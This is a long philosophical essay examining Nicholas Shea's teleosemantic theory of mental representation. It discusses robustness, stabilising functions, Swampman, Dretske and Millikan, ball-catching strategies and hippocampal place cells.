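Shea's monkey with the two buckets is a real example of bridging. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) recorded from neurons in part of the monkey's parietal cortex. Within a tenth of a second, the activity of these neurons varied in a graded way with the number of items, from 2 to 32, in the part of the scene they responded to, regardless of the items' size, density or colour. Two displays with the same number of items could therefore have similar effects on these neurons despite producing very different patterns of light on the retina. A graded response also fits Shea's description of the choice, in which the monkey reaches for whichever bucket produces more activity.

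Some neurons respond to number whether an animal sees or hears the items. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* (Nieder, 2017) describes monkeys that saw one to four dots appear one after another, or heard one to four sounds. After a delay, they had to respond if a new display contained the same number of dots. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded most strongly to the same number in both senses, such as three dots and three sounds. During the delay, about 13 per cent of the recorded prefrontal neurons responded selectively to number in both senses. When the monkeys made mistakes, the neurons responded less strongly to their preferred numbers, as we should expect if the monkeys' choices depended on these neurons.

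The evidence is mixed on Shea's claim that the parietal lobe links sights and sounds. In Nieder's experiment, some neurons preferred the same number whether it was seen or heard. Their preferences covered all four numbers in the prefrontal cortex, but not in the parietal area he studied. Even within vision, *A generalized sense of number* describes some parietal neurons that respond to the number of items shown all at once, others that respond to items shown in sequence, and a third set that respond in both cases. In humans, *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* reports maps for seen number and maps for heard number, but no region had both.

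These findings affect which contents bridging lets us attribute to a neuron. If a neuron responds to the number of items only when the monkey sees them, bridging supports the claim that it represents the number of visible items, whatever their size or colour, but not the claim that it represents number in general. A prefrontal neuron that prefers the same number of dots and sounds is a better candidate for representing number in general.

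It is also uncertain whether the monkey uses the parietal neurons specifically to judge number. The monkeys described by Pohl and colleagues stopped responding to number when experimenters silenced such neurons. But *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes another study in which inactivating parietal areas impaired judgements of colour as well as number, with no effect specific to number. These areas may help with attention or decisions of many kinds. The recordings are good evidence of bridging across inputs, but the evidence that these neurons guide the choice between buckets is weaker.

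### Patterns that don't depend on an observer

Shea argues that the unity of the squirrel's twelve histories doesn't only reflect our interest in grouping animals' movements by whether they get food. The argument uses an idea from Daniel Dennett's article "Real Patterns" (1991). Dennett holds that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing them item by item. His example is a set of printed frames of black and white stripes, partly spoiled by random dots. We could describe such a frame dot by dot, or we could say that it has alternating stripes and list the exceptions. If the second description is shorter, the pattern is there whether or not anybody has noticed it.

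Dennett applied this idea to beliefs and desires, arguing that someone who predicted people's behaviour by calculating the movements of their molecules would miss real regularities. Shea applies it to states inside animals. A full feeder is the common source of the squirrel's three inputs, and food is the common result of its four routes, whether or not a biologist is watching. Shea differs from Dennett in requiring particular inner states that carry the contents, and in not being committed to measuring patterns by the length of their descriptions.

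This is a good answer to the charge that we make the pattern up, but it doesn't settle which of the real patterns to explain. The squirrel also makes the feeder swing on every raid, whichever sign of food it detected and whichever route it took. That result is as regular as getting the nuts, but nobody would call it a success from the squirrel's point of view.

### Sánchez's dilemma

Robustness is supposed to make Shea's theory more restrictive than older theories that base content on biological function. The requirement excludes the magnetotactic bacterium, for example, because swimming along the magnetic field has a function but isn't robust. In *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, Sánchez argues that the definition of robustness can be read in two ways and that neither gives Shea what he needs.

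On the weak reading, any behaviour that natural selection has favoured for its results is robust, because such behaviour is already goal-directed in a basic way. Sánchez finds some support for this reading in the book. Shea says that robustness and selection tend to go together, and when he introduces robustness, he gives the shaking ball as an example of an outcome that isn't robust, and natural selection didn't produce that outcome either. But if all selected behaviour is robust, the robustness requirement excludes nothing that the older theories include.

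The strong reading comes from Shea's example of a plant that opens its flowers by day and closes them at night. If the plant relies on temperature alone, closing the flowers has an evolutionary function but isn't robust, because there is only one input. If the plant also responds to light, it has two ways of detecting the evening, so Shea counts the closing as robust and accepts that the plant's internal states could represent the time of day. Sánchez takes this to mean that a system needs two channels of information about the same distal condition.

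This reading excludes some selected behaviour, but Sánchez thinks it would also make Shea give up too much of his own theory. A botanist can find out how many channels a plant has by examining the plant as it is now. If having two channels is enough to show that its behaviour deserves a representational explanation, there is no need to ask about its evolutionary past. Shea would then have to drop his requirement that selection, learning or survival has stabilised the outcome.

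Shea's discussion of the bacterium *E. coli* makes it harder to tell which reading he intends. *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of one of several harmful chemicals. It then tumbles at random and sets off in a new direction, which takes it away from the chemical often enough to help it survive. Shea calls this outcome robust to biochemical variation inside and outside the cell. Sánchez infers that Shea thinks the behaviour deserves a representational explanation, but in the passage Sánchez cites, Shea says that escaping is a robust outcome that helps keep the bacterium alive and doesn't mention representation.

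Even so, the *E. coli* example fits poorly with the rest of the book. Shea denies that a plant's root represents the direction of water, because the root responds only to the water that touches it, but *E. coli* also responds to chemicals at its surface. Discussing cells whose metabolism withstands disturbances, he says that robust internal processes are not robust outcome functions, yet he praises *E. coli* partly for resisting internal variation.

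The toy device raises a similar problem. It has a single way of detecting its position, and Shea counts its different readings as a variety of inputs. But he says that a plant that turns to follow the sun has no robust outcome function, because its movement depends only on the light that reaches it. That light also comes from many directions, and the plant responds differently to each. The device can recover from a push, but so, presumably, could a plant turned around in its pot. Shea advises looking at the facts of each case to decide what counts as a different input. Sánchez is right that this leaves open which facts matter.

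### Can a matter of degree mark where content adds nothing?

In correspondence that Sánchez reports, Shea replied that robustness and stabilisation are distinct ideas that natural laws connect, and that robustness comes in degrees, with no sharp boundary between robust outcomes and others. Sánchez doesn't think degrees help. Shea wants to separate systems in which content brings some explanatory benefit from systems in which it brings none, and Sánchez thinks this requires being able to say whether robustness is present or absent.

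Shea has the stronger argument about explanatory benefit. The benefit of citing content can vary by degrees and still be zero in some cases, and we can identify those cases without drawing a sharp line further up the scale. The rifle has one input and one sequence of movements, and therefore one history, so there is nothing to unify and content adds nothing. The same is true of the flower that closes in response to temperature alone. With a second cue, there are two histories to unify and content adds a little. The squirrel has twelve histories, and a person reaching for a cup has far too many to list.

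Degrees are less help with the question of whether a state has content at all, since on Shea's theory it either does or doesn't. Sensitivity to light could take the flower from having no representations to having some, while making very little difference to how well we can explain what it does. Shea can accept this because he thinks content may exist where it is of little use. But then the boundary between having and lacking representations doesn't coincide with any large change in what representation explains.

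The bottom of the scale also depends on how we count inputs. If we counted every temperature as a separate input, the flower with one cue would have dozens. We could instead count light and warmth as a single input called "signs of day", and the flower with two cues would then have only one. But this already groups the inputs by their distal source, which is what content was supposed to do. It seems best to count separate sensory channels, as Shea does with the flower. The toy device then has one input, so only its movements and its recovery from pushes can make it robust. Shea would have to treat it as a doubtful case or explain why its readings count as separate inputs when the sun-following plant's do not.

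The faulty version of the toy device shows what is wrong with Sánchez's other charge, that history becomes unnecessary once a system has the right internal organisation. When *r* reads one unit too high, the device reaches 9 from 2, from 18 and after a push, just as robustly as the working device reaches 10. If we had only robustness and internal organisation to go on, we could say that the device succeeds in reaching 9 and that *r* correctly represents its position on a scale that starts one unit further back. To say that the device fails because *r* misrepresents its position, we need some other reason to think that it is supposed to stop at 10.

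## Stabilising processes: why the system behaves as it does

Many philosophers explain what a thing is supposed to do by its function, and explain its function by its history. On this view, the function of hearts is to pump blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, which is part of why hearts exist today.

Darwin showed how something can be explained by its effects without putting the effect before the cause. He appealed to past effects of the same type, so a heart exists today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because of the blood it will pump tomorrow. A person can also act for the sake of a future result by thinking about it beforehand, but a theory of representation can't start from a thinker without assuming what it sets out to explain.

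In 1973 Larry Wright turned this idea into a general formula, which Shea discusses in *Functions for Representation* (2018), a chapter of his book. Doing F is a function of S if

(a) the presence of S results in F, and
(b) S is present because it has this result.

Wright's formula covers learning as well as natural selection, but it also covers cases that nobody would call functions. A small rock in a stream holds a larger rock in place, and stays where it is because it holds the larger rock. A leaking gas hose poisons everyone who comes close enough to repair it, so it keeps leaking. By the formula, the hose has the function of emitting gas.

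### Four sources of function

Shea doesn't look for a better single formula. Instead, he lists the processes that usually accompany robust behaviour in nature. An output is a stabilised function of a system if one of these processes has systematically stabilised it:

- natural selection, where the output contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
- learning, where the output's results strengthened the system's disposition to produce it;
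- survival, where the system is an organism and the output contributed directly to keeping it alive.

Selection here includes the spread of traits through culture. The restriction to organisms excludes the rock and the hose, because an organism maintains a boundary, takes in energy and continually rebuilds itself.

The words "systematically" and "directly" narrow the list further. If a monkey's flailing arm knocks a snake off a branch by luck, that doesn't give flailing a function. When the monkey picks up a grape, both moving its arm and getting the grape help keep it alive, but Shea says only getting the grape does so directly. That isn't entirely clear, since sugar in the monkey's blood contributes even more directly. Shea allows that a few steps in such a chain may qualify.

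Design is a fourth source of function and needs no history of success. Engineers could build a robot that finds a power source by many routes and then uses the energy to blow itself up, an outcome that neither survival nor feedback would stabilise. Shea therefore defines a task function as a robust outcome that is also either a stabilised function or something a designer intended the system to produce. Design depends on what the designer thinks, so it can't explain how content first arises.

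In living things, robustness and stabilisation tend to occur together. An animal that can get food in more circumstances is more likely to survive and have offspring, and an animal that learns from its mistakes finds new ways to get food. This is partly why Shea expects content to support many inferences.

### What each process explains

A mechanism explains how a monkey gets a grape, while a stabilising process explains why the monkey has a mechanism that gets grapes instead of one that does something else. Some stabilising processes explain this more specifically than others.

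Survival is the least specific stabilising process. Eating grapes keeps the monkey alive, which preserves all its dispositions, including its habit of scratching its ear. Eating them makes the monkey more likely to reach for fruit tomorrow only because it is more likely to be alive then.

Learning from feedback strengthens a particular disposition. Suppose a person in an experiment earns points, later exchanged for money, by pressing the F key for one image and the J key for another. The points make that person more likely to press F for the first image and leave most of their other habits unchanged. A psychologist can explain the key presses by citing the money, without explaining why people like money.

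Natural selection is also specific, but at the level of a population. It makes animals that produce a useful outcome more common than those that do something else. It can give functions even to things an animal learns without reward. Infants look at faces and learn to tell people apart, plausibly because the learning mechanism evolved to track people by their faces. If so, the state an infant acquires by learning a new face has the function of tracking that person.

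Classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one thing goes with another, evolved to pick up any useful pattern. Evolution therefore gives a new association only the vague function of tracking something useful. The association gets a more definite function once the animal uses it in behaviour that feedback then strengthens.

### When the processes agree and when they conflict

Content should explain most when all the stabilising processes favour the same outcome. Shea's example is Jayla, a chickadee that returns to the places where she has hidden food. Natural selection favoured birds that could find their stores, Jayla has learned from finding food in these places before, and the food has kept her alive. A biologist who discovers that a state in Jayla's brain represents where the food is can expect Jayla to improve with practice and benefit from what she finds, and can expect other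 chickadees to have the same ability.

Shea contrasts this with a rat that learns to press a lever that electrically stimulates the reward centres in its brain. Learning gives the rat's behaviour a new task function, even though pressing the lever doesn't help it survive and is an evolutionary disadvantage. Shea thinks the rat's states have real content, but that representational explanation has less merit here. He doubts that content would be an important category in science if all representations were like the rat's.

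This is right about how much one can infer, but less clearly right about the explanation of the behaviour. "It pressed because it represented the lever as being there" seems to explain the rat's movement just as well as "she flew there because she represented food as being there" explains the bird's. In both cases, learning has determined what counts as success. The rat's success differs from the bird's in that a biologist can infer little from it about the rat's health, its prospects or what other rats do in the wild.

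Natural selection can also favour behaviour that gets an animal killed. The males of some spiders approach females that will eat them after mating. Paul Griffiths uses such animals to argue against basing functions on survival. Shea can accept the examples because any one process on his list is enough to give a state a function. The states that guide the male to a mate get their content from natural selection, while the states that regulate his body can get theirs from helping to keep him alive.

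### Systems assembled by accident

To show what history adds, Shea imagines an earthquake in an engineer's workshop that by chance assembles a working copy of the device that moves along a line. From the start, the copy goes to 10 from either side and returns when someone pushes it away. Then a random event changes its internal target, *t*, from 10 to 9. As with the faulty device, nothing so far determines whether it now fails to reach 10 or succeeds at reaching 9.

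Now suppose there is a charger at 10 and the device stops working if its battery runs out. After it has recharged a few times, it is still moving around partly because it has reached 10. If a change sends it to 9, that is now a failure, and misrepresentation can explain the failure.

Strictly, this version of the story doesn't fit Shea's definition, because the device is not an organism and the definition counts survival only for organisms. His other version avoids the problem. In it, *t* changes at random until the device finds the charger, and recharging then fixes *t* at its current value. This is a simple kind of learning, which the definition allows in any system. Shea could also drop the restriction to organisms, at least for task functions, because the robustness requirement would still exclude the rock and the hose, which respond to no inputs.

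Shea tells a similar story about two monkeys that lightning creates in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, picks it up and eats it. The other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. Shea says that at first neither monkey's reaching is correct or incorrect. After a while, the first monkey's way of reaching has fed it, and feedback has strengthened that behaviour, so the monkey can now reach correctly or incorrectly. The second monkey's way of reaching has not benefited it.

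Oddly, the second monkey could starve without ever misrepresenting where a grape was, because its reaching never acquires a function. But an ordinary monkey whose prism glasses made it reach 15 degrees to the right would be making a mistake, because its reaching has a history of getting food.

It is also hard to believe that the first monkey's first grape isn't a success, when it provides as much food as the tenth. Griffiths and others base functions on what will help an organism reproduce, so on their view the monkey succeeds immediately. Shea objects that almost anything would help in some circumstances. Reaching to the right of the grapes, for example, would help if the grapes were poisonous. One could count only normal circumstances, but Shea thinks that saying which ones are normal requires appealing to history. He also points out that a benefit the monkey hasn't yet received can't explain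 why it reaches as it does. This is a strong objection to using future benefits in a causal explanation, but it doesn't show that the first grape wasn't a success.

Shea admits that his verdict on the accidental device rests partly on intuition, since we could define robust outcomes as successes. He also argues that robust outcomes in nature usually have both a mechanism that explains how they come about and a history that explains why. He thinks the difference between success and failure depends on having both. He therefore accepts that an accidental monkey has no contents when it first appears. On theories that rely only on evolution, it would still have none after a lifetime of learning.

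### An exact duplicate

The best-known accidental creature is Donald Davidson's Swampman. In a 1987 passage that opens Millikan's *On Swampkinds*, Davidson imagines lightning striking a swamp, destroying his body and turning a dead tree into a physical replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that it would have no thoughts, but many philosophers see the case as an objection to theories that base content on history. The replica has the same kind of brain as Davidson, so it would behave as he would in the same circumstances. If its lack of history makes no difference to what it does, it is hard to see how content that depends on history could help explain behaviour.

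The usual reply is that representation is a scientific kind, a category scientists use because its members are alike for a reason. Millikan defines a real kind as a group that supports reliable inductions "not accidentally but for good reason". Humans resemble one another because of their shared evolutionary history, but Swampman resembles them by chance. So a biologist doesn't have to count him as *Homo sapiens*, and for the same reason a psychologist doesn't have to count his brain states as representations.

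Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, accepts this reply but argues that Swampman can be used differently. Researchers who study how toads catch prey show them cardboard cutouts of worms. The cutouts aren't prey, but researchers can take features away from them and see whether a toad still strikes, which helps identify the features of prey it responds to. Richmond uses Swampman in the same way, to take history away from representational explanations and see whether they still work.

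Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Each group studies its subject's memory and navigation and builds models that refer to representations. Richmond sees no reason why the models of Swampman would predict his behaviour less well, reveal less about his brain or be less useful in medicine. He concludes that representational explanations don't rely on a history of selection. If a scientific kind should be defined by its role in explanations, history shouldn't be part of the definition of representation.

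Shea could answer that Swampman would soon have a history of learning and survival. One of Richmond's two responses is that if a few hours of history are enough, evolution seems unnecessary to the theory. This is unconvincing because Shea's processes are alternatives, so removing one should make no difference if another remains. Richmond himself warns that experiments on brain damage can mislead in this way when a second area does the same job as the missing one.

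Richmond's other response, which is harder to answer, is to have scientists study Swampman sooner. Even in his first minute, they could explain how his brain lets him find the door. Shea would say that there is not yet any success to explain. Richmond replies that scientists can still explain why Swampman finds the door more often than chance would predict, or use a notion of success that doesn't depend on selection.

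If we sent the two swamp monkeys to the laboratories instead, the scientists who received the second monkey would probably say that it misjudges where grapes are. They would be judging it against ordinary monkeys, whose reaching has a history, or against a task they had set themselves. Without such a standard, they could predict every reach it made without needing to call any of them a mistake. Shea is therefore right that a good predictive model doesn't determine what counts as an error, though scientists can, as Richmond rightly says, do a great deal with representational models before they know anything about their subject's history.

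### Learning without selection

Davidson's replica raises the question of how the past could help explain what an animal does now. Dretske answers it in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. When a doorbell rings, the triggering cause is someone pressing the button. The structuring cause is whatever set things up so that pressing the button rings the bell, such as an electrician's work.

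Dretske thinks content explains behaviour as a structuring cause. Suppose a state in a rat's brain reliably occurs when the rat has a lever in front of it, and pressing the lever brings food. The state comes to control the pressing movement through reward. It gained this control because it indicated the lever. A state that occurred at random wouldn't have led to food often enough to gain it. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain why it now causes the rat to press.

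According to Dretske, natural selection doesn't give content this role. An insect may inherit a connection between a state that indicates predators and its escape movements. The insect's genes produced this connection, which would have developed even if the state had never indicated anything during the insect's life. *Explaining Behavior* thus relies on a common view, which *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* also defends, that selection changes how frequent traits are in a population but doesn't produce any individual's traits. Similarly, a school's entrance exam can explain why all its pupils can read without explaining how any one of them learned.

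Whether this is a reason to exclude selection depends on what we want to explain. This particular insect's genes and development more directly explain why it has the connection, but selection is a good explanation of why insects of this species have it. Shea can use the question about the species because he allows a whole lineage, not just an individual, to be the system that has a function.

Dretske's distinction makes survival look like the weakest process on Shea's list. Food keeps an animal alive and so preserves its existing connections, but doesn't form them. The distinction also reverses the ranking of Shea's examples. The rat that stimulates its own brain is an excellent case for Dretske, because learning formed the connection that makes it press the lever, whereas an inherited signal such as the honeybee's dance is a poor one.

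### Explaining success by past success

Ruth Millikan, who bases content mainly on evolutionary functions, gives selection a much larger role. Her *In Defense of Proper Functions* roughly defines a thing as having a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function and it exists partly because they did. What a signal represents then depends on the animals that respond to it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates her approach with vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call means that there is a leopard, because that is when running into a tree helps the monkeys survive.

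This approach doesn't require the call to correlate with leopards. In 1996 Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that such theories tie truth too closely to success. If the content of a call is whatever condition makes the response succeed, then "the monkey escaped because the call was true" seems to mean only that it escaped because the condition for escaping was met. Shea later compared this to Molière's joke about explaining a drug's effect by its "dormitive virtue", its power to make people sleep. He granted that the explanation is not completely empty, because it rules out luck and outside help, but thought it did little more than place one success in a pattern of others.

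Artiga replies in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* that only past successes determine content on Millikan's theory. The escape we are trying to explain is not among them, so the explanation is not circular. Godfrey-Smith had noticed this, but Shea didn't think it made the explanation more substantial. A variant of Molière's joke supports Shea. Suppose a doctor says that a pill put someone to sleep because it is of a type that has put people to sleep before. This refers only to the past and suggests that the result was no coincidence, but it doesn't explain how the pill works.

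Shea's solution was to add an input condition requiring a representation to correlate with what it represents. Millikan answered that truth can explain success without any reference to this correlation. Artiga adds that a false alarm has the same correlation with leopards as a true one, so the correlation can't explain why one response succeeded and another failed.

Artiga is right about a single response, but correlation does help to explain a run of successes. Suppose a leopard is nearby 1 per cent of the time overall, but 60 per cent of the time when a monkey gives the call. Monkeys that ran up trees at random moments would be escaping from a leopard on 1 per cent of their runs, while monkeys that ran when they heard the call would be doing so on 60 per cent. The success condition explains why running up a tree is useful when a leopard is nearby, but it is the correlation that explains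 why so many of the monkeys' runs happen when one is.

Artiga also argues that Shea's condition can't account for new representations. A honeybee may dance for a direction and distance that no bee has signalled before, and if the dance is wrong, it has never correlated with nectar at that place. Shea's 2018 theory avoids this problem by applying the correlation to a whole range of states. Someone who has learned from a few trees that the number of rings matches the age in years can tell that a tree with 42 rings is 42 years old, even if they have never seen one with that many rings. Similarly, the new dance gets its content from the general relation between dances and places.

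### Behaviour that neither succeeds nor fails

All these theories tie content to some kind of success, but Rupert doubts that cognitive science explains success. He thinks cognitive science explains deviations from the null hypothesis, which are patterns in behaviour that we wouldn't expect by chance. For example, people who have read a page of text write answers that correlate with what was on it. The scientist only needs to model what produces this correlation, even though a parent may see a child's answers as a success or a failure.

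Rupert gives many examples that are hard to describe as successes or failures. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. People refuse fudge shaped like faeces even though they know it is fudge. Psychiatrists want to know why one patient believes he is a great man and another believes he is dead. Rupert considers measuring success by a person's own goals, but this would assume that the goals already have content. Biological goals such as finding food don't seem to explain why someone doodles on a notebook or refuses to eat.

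In his reply, Shea agrees that cognitive science explains all these things, but says he was asking only what makes some behaviour a success that correct representation can explain. Success in this sense need not be good, since a person can succeed in catching a falling child or in stabbing someone. Shea also argues that some of Rupert's examples fit his own theory. Delusions cause problems in patients' lives because patients misrepresent the world, while priming depends on the physical properties of representational vehicles and not on their contents. He adds that every science deals with correlations between variables, so Rupert's alternative doesn't explain what is special about representation.

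Shea's answer works well for "stamp" and "lamp", which look and sound similar but have unrelated meanings. The fudge is a harder case. People seem to refuse it because some state in them represents faeces, but it isn't clear what task they succeed or fail at by refusing. Shea could say that the state got its content from cases in which it helped people avoid real faeces, and keeps this content when they see the fudge. Rupert anticipates this argument and objects that, on Shea's theory, two states are of the same type only if the system processes them the same way. The processing behind odd or disordered behaviour may be too different to meet this condition. Shea's reply doesn't address this objection, which depends on what happens inside the person between seeing the fudge and refusing it.

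## Internal complexity: how the outcome is produced

An animal can reach an outcome robustly, and have a long history of benefiting from it, without representing anything. Shea therefore also sets a condition on the animal's internal processing. Some of its internal states have to stand in exploitable relations to the world, and its processing of those states has to carry out an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, for reaching the outcome.

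### Robust behaviour without representation

A frog with its brain destroyed but its spinal cord intact can still wipe an irritant off its skin. It can reach a range of places on its body and use more than one limb. The neuroscientist John Krakauer used this case against Shea's theory in his review, *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* (2022). Shea replies that the frog does seem to produce a robust outcome, but may do so without representations.

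Perhaps each patch of skin has its own pathway to a movement that reaches that patch, with reserve pathways that take over when the usual leg can't move. The frog would be robust because it had many separate mechanisms, each as simple as the rifle. Alternatively, signals from the skin might all affect one state that varies with the irritant's location and guides every limb. An experimenter could distinguish these two frogs by interfering with them. Damage to a single pathway would spoil one kind of wipe, whereas an error in the shared state would send every limb to the same wrong place.

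The real frog may be more complex than a bundle of pathways. In *The spinal frog takes into account the scheme of its body during the wiping reflex*, Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980) reported that when the irritant was on a foreleg, the hind leg's movement depended on the foreleg's position. The spinal cord must therefore combine signals about the skin with signals about posture, which a fixed pathway for each patch of skin wouldn't do.

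Embryos are a clearer example. The traits that make an animal male have to develop together, and natural selection has produced several backup mechanisms that make sure they do. Shea thinks that parallel and backup mechanisms can make development robust without any representations, even though the outcome has an evolutionary function.

### Catching a ball without predicting where it will land

In 1968, Chapman showed that a baseball outfielder could reach the landing point in time just by watching how the ball appears to rise, even though this seems to require predicting where the ball will land. *No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) gives a proof, which is short if we ignore air resistance.

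Suppose the ball stays in the air for *T* seconds and travels horizontally at a constant speed *w*. After *t* seconds its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *w*(*T* − *t*). If a fielder is standing at the landing point and α is the angle between the ground and the ball, then

tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *w*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* / 2*w*

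The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, which it doesn't do for a fielder standing anywhere else along the ball's path. The table gives tan α for a ball that stays up for 4 seconds and travels horizontally at 10 metres per second, with *g* rounded to 10.

| Time | At the landing point | 10 m too far back | 5 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 s | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
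| 3 s | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 |

If the ball's rise in the fielder's view slows down, the ball will land in front of the fielder, who should run forwards. If the rise speeds up, the fielder should run back. A fielder who runs so that the ball keeps rising in view at a constant rate will arrive with the ball. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation. The fielder doesn't need to know how far away the ball is, how fast it is moving or how strong gravity is, and *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* stresses that the strategy involves no prediction of where the ball will be. Engineers have built the strategy into a mobile robot and studied how the robot caught a balloon.

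Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested whether people use this strategy in a 2009 experiment (Brown University, 2010). Eight varsity baseball and four varsity softball players wore head-mounted displays and ran after virtual balls in a space 40 feet square, while the researchers recorded the positions of their heads and gloves. Some balls rose normally and then came down in a straight line instead of a parabola, which no real ball could do.

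According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (2010), the players adjusted immediately and even caught the ball, whereas a fielder who had calculated the landing point at the start of the flight should have kept running towards it. The players changed only how they ran forwards and backwards. This counted against another theory, that fielders try to make the ball's image travel in a straight line, because a fielder doing that would also have moved sideways. The results fitted optical acceleration cancellation.

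The experiment is good evidence against a single prediction made at the start, but weaker evidence against one that the fielder keeps revising. A review, *Computational elements of natural vision*, describes a simulated fielder that constantly updates an uncertain estimate of the ball's position and velocity. When it has enough time to watch the ball, it runs just as a fielder using optical acceleration cancellation would, although it never measures or represents the relevant angle. The path a person runs therefore isn't enough to show how they chose it.

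Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, tried to distinguish between the two theories by changing gravity in virtual reality. They tested twelve people and analysed data from eleven. The balls started 40 metres away and landed 3 metres from where the person had been standing, under gravity that was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker. The cancellation model couldn't reproduce how people's running paths changed with gravity, even with extra freedom to fit the data. A model that used gravity to keep predicting the landing point fitted much better. It fitted best when it gave Earth's normal gravity a weight of about 19 per cent and the simulated gravity the rest, as if people partly expected the balls to fall normally.

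Aguado and López-Moliner argue that their model would have predicted nearly the same paths as cancellation in Fink's experiment, because gravity didn't vary there. Their claim isn't obvious, since a ball that comes down in a straight line isn't moving as it would under gravity. Their own task may also have encouraged prediction, because the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and participants had to press a button when they thought it had returned to eye level.

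People can predict a ball's motion when they have to. In *Catching What We Can't See* (Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti, 2012), 24 people used a mouse cursor to intercept simulated fly balls. In one session, the balls vanished between 750 and 1,250 milliseconds before landing. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* reports that people then relied mostly on prediction, and that those who hadn't already watched balls fall abnormally made the errors expected if they assumed normal gravity. Cancellation can't account for this, because there was no image to keep steady. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people also don't use cancellation to judge whether they could catch a ball at all.

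The two strategies also fail differently. In simulations by Höfer and colleagues, a predictive fielder coped well with random noise but ran to the wrong place when its model left out air resistance. A fielder that used the angle coped with air resistance but not noise. The predictive fielder's one false assumption explains a whole set of misses, all in the same direction.

It is thus uncertain whether human fielders rely on cancellation, but the strategy works, so a system can catch balls robustly without any state that represents where they will land. One could still say that the signal for a slowing image represents that the ball will land in front. However, if this signal has only one source and always leads to running forwards, that content helps explain why the strategy evolved or why a person learned it, and adds little to the account of how it works. The same is true of the seedling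 that reaches the light by growing against gravity.

### Algorithms and lookup tables

The toy device that moves along a line meets Shea's condition minimally. Its register *r* correlates with its position, and its internal target *t* correlates with the place where it should stop. Subtracting *r* from *t* is a sensible step towards reaching that place only because of these correlations. If *r* correlated with the temperature instead, the same subtraction would not help the device get there.

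A state usually correlates with many conditions. Shea holds that it represents the one whose correlation with it directly explains the system's success. Suppose the line gets brighter from left to right, so that *r* correlates with brightness as well as position. The correlation with position directly explains how the device reaches its target, while the correlation with brightness helps explain this only because brightness correlates with position.

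An engineer could build another device that behaved in the same way without doing any subtraction. It would use a lookup table that lists a movement for each reading of the position sensor. The row for 2 would contain "4 to the right", and the row for 18 would contain "4 to the left". Within the range of the table, nobody could tell the two devices apart by watching them work normally, but their behaviour would differ when something broke or changed.

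| Change | Device with a table | Device that subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| A small fault | If the row for 6 wrongly contains "stay", the device gets stuck at 6 when it starts at 2, but still reaches 10 from 18 | If *r* is one unit too high, the device stops at 9 from either side |
| A new target at 13 | The engineer has to rewrite every row | The engineer changes *t* |
| A longer track | There are no rows for the new positions | The device works immediately, if *r* can go that high |

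Each row of the table works like a separate rifle, so a fault in one row doesn't affect the others. Saying that the sensor reading represents the device's position therefore wouldn't help us predict which positions would cause trouble after damage. In the device that subtracts, every movement depends on the same two states. If we know that *r* misrepresents the position by one unit, we can predict what the device will do from any starting point, including untested ones.

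The contrast between tables and computing systems explains why psychologists learn more from patterns of error, brain damage and unfamiliar problems than from correct performance on familiar ones. It doesn't show that only computing systems have content. Real systems often fall between the two. For example, a table might have broad rows that each cover many inputs, or a system might calculate in familiar cases and fail in others.

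Applying this picture to brains requires finding the vehicles. Burnston, writing in *Synthese*, calls the usual approach "algorithmic homuncularism", on which distinct parts of the brain carry distinct contents and the causal relations between the parts implement the steps of an algorithm. He names Shea as an able defender of this approach but doubts it, partly because of what neuroscientists have learned by using machine learning to analyse recordings. If the same neurons contribute to many contents at once, an experimenter can't find the brain's equivalent of *r* by pointing to a particular part. This would make Shea's condition harder to test, though a pattern of activity across many neurons could still be a vehicle.

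### Place cells and replay

Shea's most detailed example of a complex internal process is the rat's hippocampus. As a rat explores a square arena, one place cell may fire only in the top right corner and another only halfway down the left side. A few dozen such cells together give a good indication of where the rat is. Cells that are next to each other in the brain don't generally correspond to neighbouring places, so they aren't laid out like a map.

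Shea is interested in co-activation, the tendency of place cells for nearby places to activate one another. A rat wouldn't need this relation between cells to learn that pulling a lever in one corner brings food, because it could use the correlation between each cell's firing and a place. When the rat is resting or asleep, place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes it has taken, which researchers call replay. Similar sequences can occur just before the rat sets off, and these correspond to the route it is about to take. These routes often lead to places where the rat has found food, or has only seen someone put food.

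Shea suggests that the rat uses such sequences to plan. In a simplified version of this account, the rat goes through several sequences that end at the food and follows the one that finishes soonest. This works because a shorter sequence usually corresponds to a shorter route.

Shea defines the correspondence precisely. Let V be a relation between cells, H a relation between places, and *f* the function that takes each cell to its place. There is a structural correspondence if, for any two cells *a* and *b*,

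V(*a*, *b*) holds if and only if H(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds.

For the correspondence to be exploitable, the system's processing must also be systematically sensitive to V, and H must matter to the tasks the system performs.

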